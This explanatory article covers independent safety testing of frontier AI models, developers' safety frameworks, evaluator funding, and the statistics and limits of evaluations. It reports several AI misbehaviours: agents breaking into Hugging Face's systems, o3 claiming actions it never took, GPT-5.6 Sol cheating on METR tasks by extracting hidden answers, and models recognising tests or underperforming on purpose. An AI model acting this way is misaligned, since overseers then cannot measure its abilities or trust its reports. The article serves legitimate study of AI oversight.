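# Independent safety evaluations of frontier AI models and the publication of detailed safety frameworks

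## Who tests frontier AI models, and what a safety framework is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Developers test these models for abilities that could do severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to the user. Many also publish a safety framework, a document setting out what they will do if a test shows danger. People from government institutes, nonprofits, universities and other companies also do some of the testing, mostly at the developer's invitation.

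### The basic terms

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its defences stop it from doing. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. In one common format, the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The British government's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has used such tasks extensively because a program can score them.

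An audit is wider than a test of the model. It checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. For example, an auditor might read a developer's access logs to find out who can actually copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which testing the model would not reveal. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to argue for independent audits of the leading developers, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

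A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the developer's models or practices. One example is the nonprofit METR, which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company in September 2026.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes many of them. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits not to release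 such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk, such as a filter that blocks answers about growing a pathogen.

Developers also publish two kinds of documents about actual models. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Developers discuss METR's results in the cards for several models that METR has tested. In a risk report, which is published periodically, a developer argues how large the remaining risk is. For example, it might argue that its models could write malicious code but that its monitoring would catch any attempt to use that code inside the company.

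### One model, from threshold to publication

Suppose a fictional developer, Fellside, has nearly finished a model called Tarn. The steps in this example resemble those that real companies and evaluators describe.

Fellside published its framework a year ago. In it, the company promises not to release a model without added safeguards if the model can meaningfully help someone with a basic science education make a known biological weapon. Fellside chose the risk, the wording and the threshold itself. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework but leaves them to define the thresholds.

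Fellside's staff now test Tarn, starting with automated questions about laboratory work. Tarn scores far above its predecessor, so Fellside runs a slower test, a human uplift study. Sixty students try to plan a set of harmless laboratory procedures that stand in for dangerous ones, half of them with Tarn and half with only an internet search. The Tarn group gets 45% of the steps right and the search group 20%. Real evaluators also use stand-ins because a direct test could be dangerous, and the AI Security Institute stresses that experts must then check whether the stand-in resembles the real path to harm. The staff also have to work on elicitation, which means getting Tarn to show its full ability through better prompts, software tools or further training. This matters because a determined attacker may get much better results from a model than careless testers do.

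Outsiders can join at this stage if Fellside invites them, though no law required developers to do so when NPR reported on the matter in September 2026. Suppose one evaluator gets access twelve days before release. That would be ordinary, since Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often have 10 to 14 days' notice. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for tests that include some manual work, and several weeks for its deepest assessments, which can include uplift studies. By those figures, twelve days is enough time to run automated questions on Tarn and probe it by hand, but not to repeat the study that the decision will depend on.

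Fellside wrote its threshold in words and its study produced numbers, so its internal safety committee must then decide, again alone, whether a rise from 20% to 45% amounts to "meaningful help". The AI Security Institute hopes eventually to define in advance which test results would lie above a threshold, so that an outsider could check the decision. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, saying they allow flexibility while the understanding of risk is still developing. However, qualitative thresholds require readers to rely on the committee's judgement.

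The committee decides that Tarn has crossed the threshold. Fellside trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a second program that scans conversations for them, and better protects the weights against theft. It may ask an outside team to attack these defences and then fix the weaknesses the team finds. But only Fellside decides whether the fixes are sufficient and whether Tarn goes on sale.

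On release day, Fellside publishes a system card with the test results, its conclusion about the threshold and the safeguards it added. The company writes the card itself, and NPR notes that details of how developers reached such results can be scant. The outside evaluator may publish its own report if its agreement with Fellside permits. Anyone can now test the public version of Tarn without Fellside's permission, but they cannot see the company's training records or the data from its uplift study. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in this way, without any company involvement. Some months later, Fellside argues in a risk report that the remaining danger from its models is low. A reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could judge whether the argument holds.

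### The evaluators and their funders

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded the group that year as ARC Evals, within the Alignment Research Center. It became a separate organization in December 2023, as TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts. METR is funded mainly by donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security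 Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide.

Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which it defines as AI systems covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the group tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, before its public release, and ran evaluations for all major developers in 2025. Philanthropy supported its early work, including through a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and philanthropy still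 funds part of its governance and research work. Apollo now also develops tools for monitoring AI agents and is first seeking customers among the organizations most advanced in developing or using agents. Some of the companies whose models it tests could therefore become its customers.

Transluce is a nonprofit that builds AI tools for inspecting other AI systems. When it tested OpenAI's o3 before release, it found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. Philanthropy funds the development of its tools, and in a fundraising appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, Transluce put earned revenue at about 20% of its funding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Docent, its software for analysing what agents do. Transluce also established the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators whose shared standard, AEF-1, sets out the minimum access, transparency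 and independence that an outside evaluation needs.

The AI Security Institute is a publicly funded part of the British government. It began building its testing team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. As a state body, it can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. It has said that the science of testing is too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

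The US government's counterpart, also publicly funded, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tests indicated that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (talk out of their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, used to lead CAISI. Such moves are common in this small field and have made the evaluators' independence a political issue. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top companies. Others told her that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to the job.

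### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

The earliest entry in METR's list of its evaluations is dated 17 March 2023 and covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, both tested in partnership with the developers. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has worked with outside testers since the launch of GPT-4. In 2023, METR also proposed that developers scale their safeguards to the abilities they measure, and Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to the copy of METR's index in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*.

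A few companies had already published safety frameworks on their own when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The sixteen promised to publish frameworks, set up accountable governance and be open about their approach to safety. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies joined later.

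Lawmakers took up the idea in 2025. SB 53, passed that year, came into force on 1 January 2026, and the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI contains guidance on risk thresholds. Meanwhile, companies kept revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind this incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, who work inside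 a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, data or staff.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Within days, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first such partner. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz says these do not fulfil Altman's promise.

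### Who signed at Seoul, and who has published a framework

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has listed the additional signatories since February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts the twenty companies by what they have published.

| What the company has published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
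| A related document (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not among the twenty. A company that has published a framework may also not have put it into practice. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades developers, lists Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own statements. It lists OpenAI's as in progress and could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had progressed.

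METR's figure of twelve published frameworks dates from December 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate comparison, also covers twelve developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted new and fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but these did not raise the total because all five developers were already on METR's list. Twelve is still the best-supported figure for early December 2026, although a smaller developer may have added a framework since METR counted. The total also depends on what counts as a framework, since METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents and none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

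## Why a developer's own tests are not enough

The promises in a safety framework take effect only when a test result triggers them, and the developer usually runs the test. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, even though technology companies have called for independent assessments. The case for outside evaluators rests on four separate claims: developers profit from favourable results, they choose what to test and report, their staff may share blind spots, and some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Each claim calls for a different remedy, and most would not justify taking testing away from the developer.

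### Developers profit from favourable results

If a model stays below a capability threshold, its developer can release it without the delay and expense of stronger safeguards. Fellside, for example, could have put Tarn on sale at once if its committee had read the same study more generously. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that this conflict of interest can affect every stage of testing: a developer might write an easy test, run it badly or interpret the result generously. They consider the danger greater when the risk is severe and when outsiders cannot verify the result. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, compares the developer to a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings to publish.

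Developers can get biased results without being dishonest. Elicitation can take weeks, and a team that hopes for a low score has little reason to keep working once it has one. Several scores that companies had published by 2025 were far below what the models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built, Anthropic got 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 from its successor, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. The gap between the two testers' scores for that version was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, and then recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

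These cases show that companies underestimated their models, but not why. Google DeepMind corrected its own figure, and Meta's model apparently lacked dangerous hacking abilities even when others tested it properly. Inexperience or lack of time could explain the low scores as well as self-interest could. Companies also publish unwelcome findings. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Companies do have an incentive to report low scores, but nobody has measured how much it distorts results. Readers of a system card still usually cannot tell whether a low score is accurate or understates the model's abilities.

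Outside evaluators can have a conflict of interest too. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator who needs repeat business from developers has a reason to assess them favourably. Even an evaluator who takes no money depends on the developer for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

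### What developers leave out of their reports

Developers also decide which tests to describe and how fully. The most careful comparison of their choices uses STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist covers the threat a test relates to, how its designers built and scored it, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people performed on it, and how the company interpreted the results.

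In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied 28 criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and then all three authors settled the disagreements. They then sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

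Of the 23 criteria in their overall tally, at least one report satisfied 16 at least partially, and eight of those fully. Individual tests did much worse:

| Model report | Criteria at least partially met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report met the remaining seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

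Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, so a reader would have seen no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier version may not have been hard enough to reveal the improvement. OpenAI was not ignoring a known standard, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

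Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini had. Anthropic's report included a test of 33 private questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

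Critics went further in 2025 and argued that most of the companies' reports did not support their conclusions about safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI placed it below its High threshold without explaining what result would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Claude Opus 4 without saying how many of three simulated computer networks the model had broken into. It wrote that Opus did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had broken into two. Readers therefore had to trust the companies' judgment of how much risk the scores implied. This does not mean that the models were dangerous, and Google DeepMind's scores on hacking were low enough to be consistent with its conclusion.

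Both criticisms concern reports from 2025, and the companies have released several generations of models since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. They looked only at question-and-answer tests on chemistry and biology, leaving out human uplift studies and attempts to break safeguards, and they acknowledged that others could reasonably score the reports differently. Their comparison is therefore good evidence of how the most open developers reported in spring 2025, but weak evidence of how they report now.

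A wider study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps in reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, but excluded dangerous capabilities. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and in some areas declining, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the information helped sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement. However, only developers could report authoritatively on matters such as where the training data came from.

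A developer could improve much of this without outside testing, for example by adding human scores and a sample question to its next system card and copying its competitors' better practices. But complete documentation would not make the tests good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present such documentation as proof of rigorous testing.

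### Blind spots that staff share

The people who train a model, design its safeguards and write its tests often work together and imagine the same dangers. If none of them thinks of an attack spread over ten messages, they will neither train the model to resist it nor test for it. The model can then get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to that attack.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation" as reasons for inviting outside testers. Anthropic described examples of such blind spots in a research paper on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, although a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. A user might also disguise a romance scam as an attempt to find a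 financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, revealing the real aim only over a long conversation. A test of single questions would miss this. Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists and political scientists in designing tests, depending on the risk. It also warns that AI models used as graders may favour models from the same company.

Anthropic's own staff identified these weaknesses, so insiders can find some of their blind spots. But outsiders have found problems too. Transluce, for example, found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that repeating a developer's test often reveals errors in how the developer ran it, hidden biases in the scoring, or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording.

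Outside evaluators don't always think differently from developers, because many used to work for them and may have kept the same assumptions. A virologist or a fraud investigator may notice more than another AI researcher would. This supports using several kinds of outside tester alongside the internal team, rather than replacing the team with a single evaluator who would have blind spots too.

### Evidence that has to stay confidential

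Even an honest developer with excellent tests could not publish everything. Detailed test questions about making a pathogen could help someone make it. A description of how testers got the best performance from a model could help attackers do the same, and it may also be commercially valuable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public transparency cannot be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and the public would need experts to interpret them anyway. In other industries, independent auditors review such details and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Even a well-intentioned developer cannot fill this role for itself, because the public would still have to take its word for the results.

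According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The researchers examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking for it.

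Part of that conclusion depended on information the public could not check. The companies told METR enough about the design of their models for it to conclude that none of the most capable ones could reason at length without writing it out. This made it more likely that people could catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning. METR says the access allowed it to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That is METR's judgement of its own work, but the design details would have been difficult to obtain any other way.

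An outside evaluator is useful to the public only if it can publish what it finds. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini on harmful prompts without showing Google the prompts or seeing the model's weights. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the encrypted prompts were then run on the model inside a protected part of Google's systems. AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. The test showed that the method works, but neither organization published a safety score, so the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

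### The case for testing in-house

Developers also have advantages that outsiders find difficult to match. Their staff know how they built the model and can test it repeatedly during training, while they can still change it. Early testing matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Embedded evaluators could watch for some of this, but someone still has to monitor the model when they are absent.

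Developers can also run experiments that are too large for almost anyone else. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it in biology and hacking to test whether a malicious user could get it to the High threshold in either. It says that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to do this, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to some of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

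Greater resources do not guarantee better elicitation, as METR's higher score on RE-Bench shows. In-house tests do expose fewer secrets. Testers may need an unreleased model that competitors would like to see, or a version without safeguards that will answer any harmful request, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. An evaluator's questions can also leak into a developer's training data, and the model may later score well because it was trained on them. AVERI's arrangement with Google reduces both risks, which weakens secrecy as a reason to keep outsiders away.

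The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. It says outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test the same claim by other methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. This arrangement would benefit the Forum's members because it lets them decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. But they are right on the practical point, since nobody else could currently do all the work if developers stopped testing.

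### Too few evaluators, and methods that fall behind

METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has since said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising money (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* relays a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and cannot keep up with all the assessments that companies and governments request. Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) found too few skilled people to staff the kind of regime proposed in Massachusetts, which would give independent organisations advance access to models and let them question the companies.

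Evaluators are also short of time and money. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and often have to share a connection that limits how many questions they can ask. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder hacking test using serious unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

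Some problems of method would remain even with more staff. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Greenblatt said that the output of these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that good methods for understanding groups of agents do not yet exist.

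Models also increasingly cheat in tests and recognise when someone is testing them, Chan told Axios. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Outside testers and developers both face these difficulties, so outside testing does not remove them. The AI Security Institute's view that the science is too young to certify a system as safe also applies to a company that certifies its own.

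### Who should do which tests

Selective reporting, shared blind spots and confidential evidence are all reasons to add outsiders to the developer's own testing. The developer's conflict of interest supports going further for the most severe risks and having someone else decide whether a test result crosses a threshold, because the developer profits from that decision. The developer could still run the tests, and outsiders would not have to repeat every one.

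Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of developing tests: a government institute can work alone, hire contractors or give grants to independent groups, or companies can develop the tests themselves. They favour a larger role for government where both companies and private evaluators have poor incentives, particularly when a test requires secret information. But they caution against exaggerating the need for secrecy, since researchers can develop many useful biology tests without a security clearance. Government institutes are also expensive, and if they did everything, independent evaluators would have less chance to grow. Combining their criteria with the evidence above suggests the following division:

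| Task | Best placed to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tests during training; very large experiments | Developers, with outsiders reviewing the methods | They have constant access, equipment and knowledge of the model |
| Tests that need classified information, such as some on weapons | Government institutes, with specialist contractors | They have security clearances and no product to sell |
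| New methods, repeat tests and public reports on confidential evidence | Nonprofits and universities | They can experiment, and they have less to gain from a favourable result if developers do not fund them |
| Specialist tests and extra capacity at busy times | Private testing firms | They can hire for a particular skill, but may depend on developers for business |
| Deciding whether a severe risk is low enough for release | A government body or independent auditor, after the developer has made its case | The developer profits from a favourable answer |

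No outside body has the staff to make the last of these decisions for every new model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that assessors who repeat tests should concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. While evaluators are scarce, the same rule would be a sensible way to choose which results they judge, as long as the developer is not the only one who decides which results are close to a threshold.

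## How an outside evaluation is done, and what access lets it show

An outside evaluator's conclusion that a model cannot do something dangerous is based on a limited number of tests of one version of the model. The conclusion's reliability depends on how the evaluator ran the tests and what the developer let the evaluator see.

### From a question to a report

Suppose Fellside, the fictional developer, invites an outside team to test Tarn's hacking ability. They first have to agree on a question. They settle on whether Tarn could break into a medium-sized company's network without an expert's help, because no test can answer "Is Tarn safe?" Real evaluators narrow their questions too. In September 2026, METR (2026) asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR stated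 that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not check the model's alignment, roughly whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model might wrongly assume it had checked both.

The team then writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what steps. For example, an attacker might find an exposed server, break in, steal an administrator's password and copy the customer records. To write the threat model, the team needs to know how people will use Tarn. If Fellside plans to let Tarn run programs and browse the web but doesn't tell the team, they may assume Tarn can only give an attacker advice and miss the risk that it could carry out the attack itself. The team could also overlook dangers that arise inside Fellside before any release.

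The team then chooses the tasks. It can reuse existing ones, which saves time and allows comparison with older models, or build new ones that fit the question better. Some must be too hard for Tarn, because if it solves them all, the team learns only the minimum it can do. METR has had this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Harder tasks would narrow the range, but they take time to build. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to speed up the training of a small language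 model.

If Tarn refuses to attack the practice network, the team can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. An attacker who got around the safeguards could use any ability the model has, so good elicitation requires a version that does not refuse. It also requires a good harness, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, according to METR (2026). The team also needs the final model, because scores from an early version of Tarn may not hold if Fellside trains it for another three weeks.

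Models give different answers to the same request, so the team runs each task several times. If it has only a few days, or a strict limit on requests per hour, it may not get enough runs to distinguish ability from luck. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra time also helps testers find mistakes in their own tasks. A broken login page makes Tarn look weaker than it is, while a password left in a visible file makes it look stronger. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect longer access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers.

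Suppose Tarn completes six of the ten tasks. The team must now judge what this means for a real company, where staff watch for intruders. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its time-horizon tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, the model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. These differences are a good reason not to read "12 hours" as "a day and a half of anyone's job", but they are a much weaker objection to comparing models that attempted the same tasks.

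Developers often hold better evidence for this step. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such measures with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. He could make the comparison only because the companies had released the data. He says he made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not published any of similar detail and quality.

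Finally, the team writes its report, from which Fellside can remove whatever the contract allows. Readers need to know which version of Tarn the team tested, for how long, with what tools, and what information it requested but did not get. Otherwise they can't tell whether Tarn failed or the team ran out of time. The findings can also go out of date quickly, for example if Fellside gives Tarn a new tool a month later. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

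### What 300 clean runs prove

Even a well-run test with a perfect result leaves more room for failure than most readers would guess. Suppose the team sends Tarn 300 requests for help with an attack, and Tarn refuses them all. Let p be the chance that Tarn fails to refuse on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

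(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate, here 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 1%, and at that rate a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. A model that failed once in every 1,000 requests would still have a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the team would need about three million runs without a failure.

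The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose the team wrote only ten requests and sent each one 30 times. If Tarn's response depends mainly on the wording, the team has effectively tested ten cases, and the upper bound for new wordings would be about 26%.

Attackers can keep trying to get past a safeguard. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An average failure rate acceptable for ordinary users may therefore be far too high against a determined attacker.

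More access can help evaluators measure rare failures. As a model writes, it computes a probability for each possible next word. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. Charnock and colleagues give this as one way deeper access makes results less noisy.

### Models that cheat or recognise the test

The arithmetic also relies on the score measuring what the testers meant to measure, and on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. METR had reason to doubt both with GPT-5.6 Sol.

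METR started to measure Sol's time horizon with a set of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to score it. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

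| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond the range METR can measure reliably |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks most informative about a strong model, which is why the last interval extends beyond five years of full-time human work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

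METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own main test contributed little to it, and some of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

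Sol also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Such awareness can weaken the evidence from a test. In the example of the 300 refusals, suppose Tarn recognised 270 of the runs as tests. Those runs show only how Tarn behaves when it believes someone is testing it. The other 30 give an upper bound of about 10% instead of 1%, and if Tarn recognised all 300, the test gives no bound on its behaviour in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly, which can hide an ability.

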